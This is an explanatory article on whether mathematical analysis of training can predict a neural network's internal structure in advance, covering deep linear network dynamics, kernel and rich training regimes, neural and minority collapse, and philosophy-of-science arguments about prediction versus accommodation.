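# When mathematical analysis of training predicts a neural network's internal mechanisms before they are observed

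## What counts as predicting a network's insides in advance?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, and training is the automatic procedure that sets them. Engineers design the procedure but do not choose the structure it produces inside the network, and for most networks nobody knows in detail how the trained function works. Researchers usually find out by examining a trained network. In a smaller body of work, theorists analyze a simplified network mathematically and derive what structure training should produce in it. The result is an advance prediction if the theorist states it before anyone has observed the structure, and an after-the-fact explanation otherwise.

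### Networks and training

A network processes its input in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies it by a matrix of weights and usually applies a simple nonlinear function, such as ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero. The weights stay fixed after training, but the numbers a layer produces, called its activations, change from input to input. A layer that produces 500 numbers has a 500-dimensional activation space, in which each input is a point.

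Training needs a measure of error, the loss L(θ), where θ stands for all the weights together. For a network that predicts the next word of a text, the loss is high when the network gave a low probability to the word that in fact came next. Gradient descent starts from random weights and repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest:

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η ∇L(θ(t))

Here ∇L is the gradient of the loss and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. As η shrinks towards zero, the sequence of steps becomes a smooth path that obeys dθ/dt = −∇L(θ). Theorists call this gradient flow, and they like it because they can sometimes solve the differential equation exactly.

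*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) points out that the architecture, data, loss and update rule are all explicit, and that an experimenter can record every weight and activation during training. It argues that the obstacle to a theory is complexity, because the equations are nonlinear and coupled, and a large model has hundreds of billions of weights.

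### Looking inside a trained network

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one running vector for each token, the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the stream after ℓ layers as a plain sum, which in simplified notation is:

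h(ℓ) = h(0) + Σ [Attn(k) + MLP(k)], for k = 1 to ℓ

The starting vector h(0) encodes the token itself. The attention term comes from attention heads, which move information from earlier tokens to the current one. Each head gives every available token a weight and adds a weighted mixture of the information it reads from them. The MLP term comes from a small ordinary network that works on each token separately. Because the stream is the sum of these contributions, a researcher can examine what any single component added.

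Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a network computes its output from its weights and activations. Researchers look for features, which are properties of the input that the network represents internally, often as directions in activation space. They also look for circuits, which are sets of connected components that together produce a given behaviour. Much of the early work was manual. For example, researchers inspected the neurons of recurrent networks one at a time and found some that tracked quotation marks, brackets or line length. Simon and colleagues describe the field as still largely qualitative. Barez and colleagues note recent calls for interpretability claims that an experiment could refute, and an advance prediction is such a claim.

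The most common way to check such a prediction is with a linear probe. Suppose a theory implies that a layer represents some quantity y. The experimenter runs many inputs through the network, records the layer's activations h, and fits a matrix W and a constant b so that Wh + b is as close as possible to y. If the fit also holds on new inputs, the activations encode y in a form that a linear map can read out. The probe is kept linear because a more flexible one might itself compute y from information that the network never combined. Barez and colleagues stress that even a good linear fit shows only that the information is present, not that the network uses it. To test whether the network uses it, the experimenter has to change the activations and observe the effect on the output.

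### Toy networks and where a theory can start

Full-size networks are too complicated to solve, so theorists work with toy networks, where the network or its task is simple enough for a researcher to analyse mathematically or inspect completely. Some toy networks have no nonlinear functions, so the whole network is a product of matrices. Others keep the nonlinear functions but learn an invented task whose answer the researcher knows.

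Simon and colleagues reproduce an earlier experiment in which a "teacher" network with three ReLU neurons labels points in the plane, and a "student" with 200 neurons learns to imitate it. The experimenters train the student twice, changing only a constant that multiplies its output. The loss falls both times. With the constant at 0.1, the student's weights grow and gather around the directions of the teacher's neurons. With the constant at 30, the weights hardly move, and nothing resembling the teacher forms inside the student. Theorists call the first outcome rich training and the second lazy.

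That result shows why the path of training is the most natural thing for a theorist to analyse. The theorist writes down the starting weights and the gradient, then follows the weights through time to find where they end. Only this approach is strictly an analysis of training. It is also the hardest to carry out once a network is nonlinear, and many predictions in the literature start from something other than the path of training.

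One alternative is to simplify the loss until its minimum can be described exactly, then conjecture that training ends there. Theorists derived minority collapse this way, in which a classifier trained on very unequal numbers of examples per class stops separating the rare classes in its last layer. Another alternative starts from an ideal predictor. For a data source with known rules, probability theory determines what a perfect forecaster would have to keep track of, and the theorist conjectures that a well-trained network keeps track of the same thing. The fractal of belief states, a pattern formed by the probabilities such a forecaster gives to the source's hidden states, is a prediction of this type. A theorist can also start from the statistics of the data, such as how often words occur together, and derive the arrangement of a network's features from them with little reference to the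 network.

An optimum, an ideal predictor or a table of word counts is defined without reference to gradient descent, so a theorist needs a further argument to connect it with what training produces. For the optimum, theorems make this connection in some cases, and the theorist can then calculate the result of training without following its steps. Simon and colleagues cite proofs that a broad class of networks, trained with the usual classification losses, converge to max-margin solutions, which separate right from wrong answers by the widest gap for a given size of weights. They also describe a limit with unlimited training time and vanishingly small weight decay, which constantly pulls all weights towards zero. In that limit, training first minimises the loss and then finds the smallest weights that achieve it.

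The ideal predictor is less closely connected to a network's internals. A network whose loss is close to the minimum must output nearly the ideal probabilities, so it must preserve the distinctions those probabilities depend on somewhere in its activations. This does not determine what form the distinctions take there, and it is an additional conjecture that the form is a tidy geometric one.

The argument for the statistics of the data is mainly empirical. Networks with different architectures and random initializations often end up with similar representations, which suggests that much of a representation's structure comes from the data. Simon and colleagues cite such work, along with a recent finding that the apparent convergence depends heavily on the similarity measure used.

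### Is a prediction worth more than an explanation?

Philosophers of science call fitting a theory to known evidence "accommodation", and they have argued since the nineteenth century over whether successful prediction deserves more credit. William Whewell held that a theory that correctly predicts something surprising cannot have done so by chance. John Stuart Mill answered that such successes impress only the ignorant, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) recounts.

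Lakatos (1970), in *Science as Successful Prediction*, argued that amending a theory to cope with awkward results counts as progress only if the new version also predicts some novel fact, one that the old version made improbable or ruled out. Experiments must then confirm at least some of these predictions. By that standard, a derivation that recovers a known structure in a network and implies nothing further is not an advance.

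*Theory-Confirmation and History* (Worrall, 2006) rejects the emphasis on whether evidence was known before the theory. Astronomers knew about the irregularity in Mercury's orbit well before general relativity, but Einstein did not use it to construct the theory, and Worrall sees no reason why it should count for less than a new observation. He objects instead to ad hoc fitting. For example, a creationist can always assert that God placed fossil-like patterns in the rocks in 4004 BC. This version of creationism entails the fossil record but gains no support from it, because the creationist took the detail from the record.

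Scientists can also legitimately use data to fill in a theory, as in Worrall's example from optics. The wave theory of light does not specify the wavelength of sodium light. An experimenter can pass the light through two slits a distance d apart, measure the distance X from the central bright fringe to the next one on a screen at distance D, and calculate the wavelength as λ = dX/√(X² + D²). For anyone who already accepts the wave theory, the measurement strongly supports that value of λ. It does not support the wave theory itself, because any value of X would have given some wavelength. The test is whether the theorist needed the evidence to fix a free part of the theory. This depends on the logical relation between theory and evidence, not on when the evidence was discovered.

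Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, argue instead that the danger of accommodation, or building a theory to fit data already in hand, is overfitting. Measurements contain noise, and a curve flexible enough to pass through every point fits the noise as well as the pattern, so it predicts new points badly. One guard against this is the statistician Hirotugu Akaike's score, which is the logarithm of the probability that a model's best-fitting version gives to the data, minus k, the number of adjustable parameters. In their example, a scientist named Penny builds a theory on part of the data and correctly predicts the rest, while another, Annie, builds hers on all of it. If an outsider can compute the score of both theories, knowing who predicted what adds no further evidence. But when the outsider cannot see how the theories were built,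 Penny's success is evidence that she did not overfit. They suggest that accommodation is a bad method only where it lacks protection against overfitting.

Douglas and Magnus (2013), in *State of the field*, object that Hitchcock and Sober's argument covers the step from noisy data to a pattern, but not the step from a pattern to a theory that explains it. Noise is a minor worry with toy networks, because anyone can retrain them a hundred times, but a problem closely related to overfitting is serious. A theorist of training chooses the architecture, the loss, the size of the starting weights, the data distribution and the limit in which to analyze them. Someone who already knows what the network contains can try combinations of these until one yields the right answer, and the finished derivation will show only the combination that worked. Hitchcock and Sober themselves allow that a theory's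 basic commitments can behave like adjustable parameters.

Worrall's position seems right when each assumption in a derivation is independently justified and none of the constants come from the trained network. A reader can check such a derivation line by line, so its date is only of historical interest. Few derivations about networks meet this standard. When a reader cannot tell how many other assumptions the theorist tried, a prediction made before the observation is useful evidence that nobody tuned the assumptions to fit the result.

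### How to judge a case

The value of a given case depends mostly on three questions. The first is whether anyone already knew of the structure. Often it was partly known. Experimenters may have seen it in one type of network before a theorist derived it for another, or they may have known its rough shape while the theory added a detail, in which case only the detail is an advance prediction. Sometimes the structure had already been published but the theorist did not use it. Worrall would give full credit in that case, but outsiders can seldom confirm that the theorist worked without it.

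A prediction should also be specific. In a thought experiment by the philosopher Patrick Maher, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one person correctly predicts 99 coin tosses and another recites the same 99 results after watching them. Most people would trust only the first person's prediction of toss 100. The chance of 99 lucky guesses is (1/2)⁹⁹, so it is far more likely that the predictor has some reliable method. The predictor's success is convincing because there were so many ways to be wrong. In the teacher and student experiment, a prediction that the weights will change could hardly be wrong in the rich case. A prediction that they will gather around the teacher's three directions could easily be wrong, and a formula for how fast they gather could be wrong even more easily.

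The remaining question is where somebody checked the prediction, and there are three main settings:

- the toy network that the theory describes;
- an ordinary trained network, such as an image classifier with a standard design and real photographs;
- a pretrained language model, which has learned from large amounts of natural text.

Agreement in the toy network is the weakest result of the three, because the experiment is designed to satisfy the theory's assumptions. The experiment can catch an algebra error or a poor approximation, but it cannot test whether the assumptions hold elsewhere. An ordinary network breaks several of them, and a pretrained language model breaks more. In a language model, the experimenter also may not know what quantity a probe should look for.

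The evidence on the first question, whether the derivation or the observation came first, usually comes from the papers themselves, and care with the other two questions doesn't remove this weakness. A theoretical paper normally presents the mathematics before the experiments, even if the work happened in a different order. A toy network can take minutes to train, so an author can easily look at the result before finishing the derivation. Douglas and Magnus imagine a scientist who secretly gathers evidence, fits a theory to it and then publicly "predicts" the same result. They think such deception is rare. It is much harder to rule out innocent versions, in which a half-remembered plot guides the choice of assumptions, and Douglas and Magnus accept that it is difficult to establish whether a scientist used a known result. The order is most certain when one group publishes the prediction and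 another group later runs the test.

Accommodation has one advantage. In *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, Dellsén (2025) observes that a scientist who fits a hypothesis to existing data has no motive to doctor the data to suit it, whereas a scientist with a prediction at stake does. This advantage is smaller in this field than in most, because other people can usually retrain a toy network and check the result.

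Selective reporting is the larger problem. The philosopher Deborah Mayo discusses a study that compared many infant experiences, such as weaning and toilet training, with later traits such as nail-biting. It found several high correlations, but with so many pairs, some were likely to appear by chance. Similarly, if fifty theorists each derive a structure and look for it, and only those who find it write a paper, the literature will consist of successes even if the theories are poor. Failed predictions about the inside of a toy network are rarely publishable, and nobody seems to have counted how many have been dropped. The published ratio of hits to misses therefore doesn't show how often such theory works. The failures that were published, often because a second group tested what the first had only derived, are more informative than their small number suggests.

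## Can the order in which a network learns be calculated?

The order can be calculated for deep linear networks, which are toy networks without nonlinear functions, and the formula has no fitted constants. In the two-layer version, a matrix W1 turns the input x into hidden activations h = W1x, and a second matrix W2 turns those into the output ŷ = W2h. A single matrix equal to W2W1 would give identical outputs, so the extra layer doesn't expand what the network can compute, but it changes how the network learns because the gradient for each matrix depends on the other. In *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018) used solutions they first published in 2014 to calculate the contents of the hidden layer throughout training.

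### Solving the linear network

With squared error as the loss, the training data affect this network only through two tables of averages. Σx records how the inputs vary together, and Σyx records how each output varies with each input. Gradient flow gives

τ dW1/dt = W2ᵀ(Σyx − W2W1Σx)

τ dW2/dt = (Σyx − W2W1Σx)W1ᵀ

where ᵀ swaps a matrix's rows and columns, and τ sets the unit of time. The bracket is the part of the input-output relation that the network still gets wrong.

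These equations are hard to solve from arbitrary starting weights, so Saxe and colleagues restrict the problem. They take a learning rate so small that the weights change little over many examples, which justifies using averages. They also assume whitened inputs, meaning that different inputs are uncorrelated and vary equally, so Σx is the identity matrix and drops out of the equations. The whitening assumption holds, up to a constant, when every item has its own input unit and appears equally often. It fails for photographs, because neighbouring pixels tend to be similar.

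Everything left to learn is now in Σyx. The singular value decomposition splits this table into modes:

Σyx = s1u1v1ᵀ + s2u2v2ᵀ + …

Each mode pairs a pattern v across the inputs with a pattern u across the outputs. Its singular value s measures how strongly the two patterns are associated in the data.

The last assumptions concern the starting weights, which have to be small and aligned with the modes. Alignment gives every mode a separate channel through the hidden layer. If c is the strength of a mode's connection into the hidden layer and d the strength of its connection out, the matrix equations split into one pair per mode:

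τ dc/dt = d(s − cd)

τ dd/dt = c(s − cd)

The network's current strength for the mode is a = cd, and the product rule gives τ da/dt = (c² + d²)(s − a). The pair of equations also implies that c² − d² never changes during training. If both start near zero, they stay nearly equal, so c² + d² is close to 2a, and

τ da/dt = 2a(s − a)

Biologists use the same equation for a population that grows until it runs out of food. From a starting value a₀, its solution is

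a(t) = s e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/a₀)

Random weights are never exactly aligned with the data, but when they are small, the stray connections between modes are also small and decay during training. Saxe and colleagues trained networks from small random weights and found that the measured curves followed the formula closely.

Suppose τ = 1 and every mode starts at size a₀ = 0.001. A mode of strength s reaches half its final size at time ln(s/a₀ − 1)/(2s), which is about 1.33 for a mode of strength 3 and about 3.45 for a mode of strength 1. When the strong mode is half learned, the weak one has reached 1.4% of its final size. The strong mode passes 90% at time 1.70, and the weak one does not pass 10% until 2.35. Between those two times the loss hardly changes, so its curve looks like a staircase. Starting the modes smaller lengthens the wait before each rise but does not change how long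 the rise takes. If they start at 0.000001, the two modes reach half their final size at times 2.49 and 6.91.

The stepwise learning of modes depends on the second layer. In a network with only one weight matrix, each mode follows τ db/dt = s − b, and every mode that starts near zero is half learned at about time 0.69τ, whatever its strength s.

The solution also describes the hidden layer. Along the direction for a given mode, item i sits at √a · vᵢ, so modes enter the hidden layer one after another. The theory predicts the distances and angles between items, but not what a single neuron will do, because the directions depend on the random initial weights.

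### Broad categories and rings

One of the datasets has four items: a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. All four share one property, the two animals share another, the two plants share a third, and each item has one of its own, such as flying for the canary. The strengths of the modes are in the ratio √7 : √3 : 1 : 1. The strongest mode covers what all the items share, the next separates animals from plants, and the two weakest separate bird from fish and tree from flower. A two-layer linear network therefore learns the broad distinction before the fine ones. Saxe and colleagues derived the same order for any data in which properties pass down a branching tree with occasional random changes.

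Under the formula, the network's estimate that a salmon can fly also rises for a while. The first two modes both raise it, because salmon are animals and one of the two animals flies. It falls only once the network learns the bird-fish mode. A one-layer network never makes this kind of temporary error.

Most of this explains results that were already known. In 2004, Rogers and McClelland had published a simulation in which a nonlinear network separated animals from plants, then birds from fish, then individual items, and psychologists had described a similar order in children. McClelland also co-wrote the theory, so the theorists knew what they were trying to derive. The theory did add a reason for the order and a condition under which it changes. If items in different categories tend to have opposite properties, a middle level such as "bird" can become stronger than the level above it, and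 the network then learns the middle level first.

The result for rings has a better claim to be an advance prediction. Imagine items arranged like the stops on a circular bus route, with neighbours sharing more properties than distant stops. The table of similarities looks the same from every stop, and the modes of any such table are waves around the ring. The slowest waves are the strongest if similarity falls with distance. After a uniform mode that treats all items alike come two waves of equal strength that go round the ring once, a cosine and a sine. They enter the hidden layer together, and they put item i of n at

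(cos 2πi/n, sin 2πi/n)

which is a point on a circle. Faster waves then bend the loop into further dimensions. Saxe and colleagues used 20 items, and with their settings the single-cycle waves have about 75% of the uniform mode's strength, the two-cycle waves 50% and the fastest wave 18%. The fastest wave should therefore take roughly four times as long to learn as the circle.

Saxe and colleagues used the formula to calculate this specific shape and the order in which it develops, instead of observing them in a trained nonlinear network. The result was limited to linear networks for some time, though researchers later found the months of the year arranged in circles inside language models.

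### Does the order survive in nonlinear networks?

The 2004 simulation matches the overall pattern the linear theory predicts, but it is weak evidence because it came before the theory. In a later test, reported in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) trained a small convolutional network, a standard design for images, to recognise handwritten digits. Each training image also had one bright pixel whose position indicated the correct digit. To find out which cue the network was using, they showed it images in which the pixel indicated the wrong digit.

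Under ordinary gradient descent, the network relied on the shape of the digit alone for a long time and began using the pixel later. Dragutinović and colleagues took two growth curves of the kind the linear theory gives, one per cue, and used them to calculate how much the network should rely on each. The results resembled the measured accuracies. However, they could not calculate the strengths of the two cues from the images, so they assumed them. The experiment therefore supports the shape of the curves and the finding that the network learns one cue at a time, but it could not have revealed an error in the timing. It also measured the network's answers, not its hidden layer.

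Larger networks show the staircase under some conditions. Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, cite reports of stepwise loss curves in residual networks, convolutional networks and vision transformers as experimenters vary the size of the initial weights or a related scale. This dependence on scale suggests that the linear solution, which assumes small initial weights, may not hold when they are large. Saxe and colleagues show that scale also matters in their toy networks. Two networks that began with tiny random weights ended with different neurons but nearly identical internal similarities between items, while two that began with large weights learned the same task but ended with internal similarities that did not match.

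### The infinitely wide network

A rival simplification keeps the nonlinear functions and makes each layer infinitely wide. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, showed that training becomes simple in this limit. For two inputs x and x′, the neural tangent kernel is

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)

where f is the network's output and ∇ takes its gradient with respect to all the weights. The kernel measures how much a training step on x′ changes the output at x. With squared error, the vector r of errors on the training examples obeys dr/dt = −Kr. In most networks K changes along with the weights, which makes the equation as hard as any other. At infinite width K stays constant. The equation is then linear, and the part of the error along an eigenvector of K with eigenvalue k shrinks as e^(−kt).

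So the order of learning is calculable here as well, and for nonlinear networks. The trouble is that nothing of interest happens inside. Take a network with m hidden neurons,

f(x) = (1/√m) Σ aᵢσ(wᵢ·x)

The factor 1/√m keeps the output at a moderate size when the neurons start at random, because their contributions mostly cancel. It also makes the gradient for each neuron about 1/√m, so over a fixed training time each neuron's weights move by about 1/√m. This changes the neuron's contribution by about 1/√m times 1/√m, or 1/m. But training coordinates the changes across all m neurons, so they add up to a change of order one. With a million neurons, the output can reach the right answer while each neuron's weights shift by about a thousandth. The hidden features remain those of the random starting network, and training only changes how the network combines them.

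Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, showed that width is only one route to lazy training, in which a network behaves throughout like its own straight-line approximation around the starting weights. For squared error they give a sufficient condition, which is that

κ = ‖f₀ − y‖ · ‖D²f‖ / ‖Df‖²

is much smaller than 1. The first factor is the distance from the starting output f₀ to the target y. Df is the rate at which the output changes with the weights, and D²f is the rate at which Df itself changes. If an experimenter multiplies the output by a constant α and keeps the starting output near zero, κ falls as 1/α. Any such model becomes lazy when α is large enough, however narrow it is.

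The kernel limit would be a good guide to practical networks if they were lazy, but they probably are not. Chizat and colleagues found that convolutional networks for computer vision perform worse when made lazy, at best about as well as some classical linear methods. They concluded that laziness is unlikely to explain the success of neural networks. They also ran a version of the teacher-and-student experiment in 100 dimensions, where the student's errors on new data grew as its starting weights got larger. The evidence from image networks is indirect, because it compares accuracy and does not measure how far the features moved. The neurons that track quotation marks or line length in trained language networks also suggest that practical networks are not lazy, because a random network would be unlikely to contain them.

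### Letting the features move again

Theorists responded by keeping the infinite width but scaling the output by 1/m instead of 1/√m, and raising the learning rate to compensate. Each neuron then has so little influence that its weights must move by order one before the output can change by order one. Chizat and colleagues bound the average κ of a two-layer network, up to a constant, by 1/√m + 1/(mα), where α is the factor in front of the sum. Both terms vanish as the network widens if α = 1/√m, but the second term stays at 1 if α = 1/m, so the bound no longer guarantees lazy training.

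Maximal update parameterization extends this idea to every layer of a deep network. It sets each layer's starting weight size and learning rate according to its width, so that the activations in every layer change as much as possible without diverging. This lets engineers tune settings such as the learning rate on a small model and transfer them to a large one, as Simon and colleagues note.

Rich training in this limit is much harder to solve than lazy training. For two layers, the 1/m scaling leads to a partial differential equation for the population of neurons, which rarely has a closed-form solution. The theory establishes that features will change, but usually not what they will become. To predict particular features, theorists usually return to the case of small starting weights.

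Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025), in *Alternating Gradient Flows*, place the three regimes on one scale for two-layer networks. Very large starting weights give the kernel regime, an intermediate scale corresponds to maximal update parameterization, and very small weights give stepwise learning. The linear network contains both extremes in a single equation. Since c² − d² keeps its starting value, call it Δ, the equation for a mode without the assumption of a small start is

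τ da/dt = √(Δ² + 4a²) · (s − a)

With Δ = 0 this is the staircase equation. If Δ is much larger than s, the square root is almost constant, so the strength of a mode barely affects how fast the network learns it. For example, if Δ = 10 and the initial output is zero, c starts at √10 and d at zero. Modes of strength 3 and 1 both reach half size at about time 0.07, and the connections into the hidden layer grow by only 4% and 0.5% respectively over the whole of training. *Exact learning dynamics of deep linear networks with prior knowledge*, by Braun, Dominé and colleagues, gives exact solutions for networks that begin with structured knowledge, including how the kernel changes during training.

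### Stepwise learning in other architectures

Kunin and colleagues extend the staircase to two-layer networks with a range of nonlinear functions. When all the weights are tiny, a neuron's direction can change much faster than its size. Each neuron turns towards whatever would best reduce the remaining error, and the neurons hardly affect one another because their outputs are close to zero. Eventually one grows large enough to affect the network's output noticeably, and the loss drops. The active neurons settle, the remaining error changes, and the small neurons begin to turn towards a new target. Calculating these two phases in turn gives the order, timing and size of the drops. In linear networks the method recovers the singular modes, and in networks trained on modular arithmetic it gives the order in which Fourier features appear. It matches experiments in several architectures. Kunin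 and colleagues have proved convergence to the true path only for diagonal linear networks, a very simple class in which each input has its own separate pair of weights.

*Make Haste Slowly* (2025) starts more directly from the linear solutions, analysing ReLU networks by calculating how linear modules train. Rawal and DeWeese describe a 2026 framework by Zhang and colleagues that accounts for staged learning in linear, ReLU, convolutional and attention networks. In simplified attention without its usual nonlinear function, the stages of learning depend on how the designer writes the weights. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) recounts an earlier analysis in which one form learns everything in a single drop in the loss and another learns one mode at a time, from the strongest to the weakest.

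Rawal and DeWeese calculate how long the first plateau in training lasts for deep networks with smooth nonlinear functions and a single output, when r of the layers start with weights of small size ε. The duration is proportional to ln(1/ε) if r is 2 and to 1/ε^(r−2) if r is 3 or more. Making ε ten times smaller therefore makes the plateau ten times longer with three small layers and a hundred times longer with four. The total number of layers affects only the constant of proportionality.

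They also found that when the target contains several features, all of them leave the first plateau together, in proportions fixed in advance. This agrees with the linear theory of stepwise learning, because with one output Σyx has a single row and hence a single mode. The linear theory applies early in training because a smooth nonlinear function is almost a straight line near zero, so the network at first behaves like a linear one. Any stepwise learning would have to come from several outputs or from later in training, which their analysis does not cover. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) lists proofs of stepwise learning for linear networks and for two-layer nonlinear networks on particular data, and describes the full course of training in deeper networks as an open problem.

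All of these results assume gradient descent, and the order can reverse under another training rule. Muon, an optimizer that DeepSeek used to train its V4 language model, takes the matrix of proposed weight changes and sets all its singular values to roughly 1, so that the changes are as large for weak modes as for strong ones. Dragutinović and colleagues analyse a simplified version of Muon in the two-layer linear network, where c and d grow at the same constant rate for every mode. In suitable units, a = t² until it reaches s at time √s. Weaker modes therefore finish first, with a mode of strength 1 finishing at time 1 and a mode of strength 3 at about 1.73.

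The choice of optimizer can also change the final hidden layer. In another of their experiments, a linear network received the same four concepts in seven different input codes and had to report them through seven outputs, but training included only some of the input-output pairings. Gradient descent produced a shared hidden layer of rank about 4, the true dimension of the task, and the network handled pairings that were absent from training. The simplified Muon fitted the training data just as well but produced a hidden layer of much higher rank, and the network failed on most of the new pairings.

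## Can the geometry of a classifier's last layers be derived?

Theorists have derived the geometry of the last layers for simplified classifiers, mostly by finding the minimum of the loss instead of following the weights through training. One derivation led to a prediction about ordinary image networks that was later confirmed. Another showed that the minimum changes when the theory includes several layers, although training often still ends in the arrangement derived from the simpler theory.

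### Neural collapse

A network that sorts images into K classes ends in a linear layer with one classifier vector w_k for each class. The earlier layers turn an image into a list of activations h, and the network picks the class with the highest score w_k·h. The usual loss is cross-entropy, which for an image of class y is

−log( e^(w_y·h) / Σ e^(w_k·h) )

with the sum over all K classes. This loss never quite reaches zero, so the weights keep changing after the network classifies every training image correctly.

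Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained 480 networks well into that late phase. They used three standard designs (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet) and seven image datasets. The last layer tended towards the same pattern each time, which they named neural collapse:

- the activations for all training images of a class converge on the class mean;
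- the class means, measured from their common centre, become equally long and form equal angles;
- each classifier vector points in the direction of its class mean;
- the network in effect picks the class whose mean is nearest to h.

The angle between the means follows from the symmetry. The K means, measured from their centre, add up to zero. If each has length 1 and every pair has cosine c, the squared length of their sum is K + K(K−1)c. This must be zero, so c = −1/(K−1). Three means form an equilateral triangle and four form a regular tetrahedron. With ten classes the cosine is −1/9, an angle of about 96°. Mathematicians call this arrangement a simplex equiangular tight frame, or simplex frame for short.

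An average cosine of −1/(K−1) is weak evidence for a simplex frame. Abrahao (2026) points out in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* that any K centred vectors of equal length have this average, however irregular their arrangement. Only the equality of the individual angles is informative. Papyan and colleagues measured this and found that the angles became more equal during training.

They also found that their networks became more accurate on new images during this phase. But Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, showed several settings in which stronger collapse on the training images was associated with worse test performance.

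### A derivation after the fact

Several groups soon derived neural collapse from a drastic simplification. The version in Fang, He and colleagues (2021), *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model*, keeps the last layer and discards the rest of the network. The activations h become free variables, which the optimiser can place anywhere within a limit on their size:

minimise the average loss over all training images, subject to

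average of ‖w_k‖² ≤ E_W and average of ‖h‖² ≤ E_H

The second average gives every class equal weight, however many images it has. The two limits stand in for weight decay. Without them, the optimiser could keep lowering the loss by making all the vectors longer. A closely related version, the unconstrained features model, usually replaces the limits with penalties. Both versions leave out the images, on the grounds that a large network is flexible enough to send its training images almost anywhere. They keep only the class labels and the number of images in each class.

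Fang and colleagues proved that when all classes are the same size, every global minimum of this problem is a simplex frame with all four properties of neural collapse. This explained collapse after the fact, since they built the model in response to the observation. They also used the observation to support one of the model's assumptions, that the limit on h uses the square, by showing that with three or more classes, collapse disappears under any other power. By Worrall's criterion, the observed collapse then supports that choice within the model, but not the model itself. Fang and colleagues also gave a separate argument for the square, which they described as heuristic.

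### The prediction about rare classes

Fang and colleagues then asked what the same model implies when some classes have far more images than others. Suppose each common class has n_A images and each rare class n_B, and call R = n_A/n_B the imbalance ratio. The unequal class sizes break the symmetry, so the simple formula for the minimum no longer applies. But the loss and the limits depend only on the inner products among the class means and classifier vectors. The problem becomes convex when rewritten in terms of those inner products, so a computer can reliably find its global minimum.

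In the solutions, the classifier vectors of the rare classes moved closer together as R increased and merged into a single vector at a finite ratio R₀. Beyond that point, the network gives all the rare classes equal probability for any image, so it cannot tell them apart. Fang and colleagues called this minority collapse.

A rough calculation shows why the merger can happen at a finite ratio. If the rare classes start merged, and their classifier vectors then move apart by a small distance δ and their class means by ε, the scores that distinguish one rare class from another change by about δε. This lowers the average loss by about pδε, where p is the fraction of images in rare classes. The move also uses up part of the two size limits, in amounts proportional to δ² and ε², which leaves less for the common classes and raises their loss. The decrease and the increase shrink at the same rate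 as the move gets smaller, so once p is low enough, the increase is larger for every small δ and ε, and the merged arrangement is stable.

The finite threshold was a numerical result. Fang and colleagues proved only the limiting case, that the differences between the rare vectors go to zero as R goes to infinity. Wu and Papyan (2024) report in *Linguistic Collapse* that later work characterised the threshold.

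Fang and colleagues tested the prediction by training VGG13, a 13-layer convolutional network, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They kept all 5,000 images in each of seven classes, cut the other three to 5,000/R images each, and measured the average cosine between the three rare classes' classifier vectors. The cosine rose to 1 as R increased, and it reached 1 close to the ratio the model predicted for both strengths of weight decay they tried. With stronger weight decay, the vectors merged at a smaller R. The model also implies this, because tighter size limits lower R₀.

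To draw the predicted curves, Fang and colleagues set E_W and E_H from the sizes of the vectors in the trained networks, so nobody could have calculated the transition point before training. The agreement is still informative, because they measured lengths and predicted angles. Predicting the merger itself, and the direction in which weight decay shifts it, required no measurements.

Minority collapse also appeared in VGG11 and ResNet18, on CIFAR-10 and on a dataset of clothing images, with different numbers of common and rare classes. But in ResNet18 with seven common classes, the cosine reached 1 only at ratios of 5,000 for CIFAR-10 and 3,000 for the clothing images, which leave one or two images in each rare class.

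The model also implies a partial remedy. Repeating each rare image r times during training should have the same effect as having r times as many rare images, so the merged vectors should separate, and they did. On the clothing images with R = 1,000 and three common classes, repetition raised VGG11's test accuracy on the rare classes from 15% to 41%. Too much repetition lowered test accuracy, which a model of the training loss alone cannot predict.

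This is one of the better advance predictions about ordinary networks. Engineers already knew that classifiers do badly on rare classes, but not that the classifier vectors for those classes would merge completely at a finite imbalance ratio. The prediction could easily have failed, because the model leaves out almost the whole network. The main weakness is that the same group made the prediction and ran the test, so the only evidence that the prediction came first is their own statement.

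### More layers favour fewer dimensions

Experimenters had meanwhile found signs of collapse in layers before the last one. Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2024) extended the theory to these layers in *Neural Collapse versus Low-Rank Bias*. Their model again starts from free activations, but passes them through several weight matrices with ReLU functions in between. It uses squared error and applies weight decay to the activations and all the weight matrices. Because the model has no bias terms (constants added to the scores), the collapsed class means are at right angles to one another instead of forming a simplex frame. With ten classes, the means span ten dimensions in every layer, so their matrix has rank 10.

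Weight decay in a deep network makes high rank expensive. Ignore the ReLUs for the moment and suppose that D matrices multiply together to give a matrix with singular values s₁, s₂ and so on. The cheapest way to build it spreads each singular value evenly over the factors, so that each factor contributes s^(1/D). The total of the squared weights is then

D × (s₁^(2/D) + s₂^(2/D) + …)

As D increases, each term with nonzero s approaches 1, so the sum approaches the number of nonzero singular values. For example, ten singular values of 1 have the same sum of squares as five of √2, but the sums in brackets are 10 and 7.1 for D = 2, and 10 and 5.9 for D = 4.

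A network needs ten distinguishable outputs for ten classes, and Súkeník and colleagues found a way to get them from five dimensions. Each class can be named after one of the ten possible pairs of the letters A to E. The middle layers have one kind of neuron for each letter, active for the four classes whose names contain it. Class AB, for example, activates the A and B neurons. All the class means therefore lie in a five-dimensional space.

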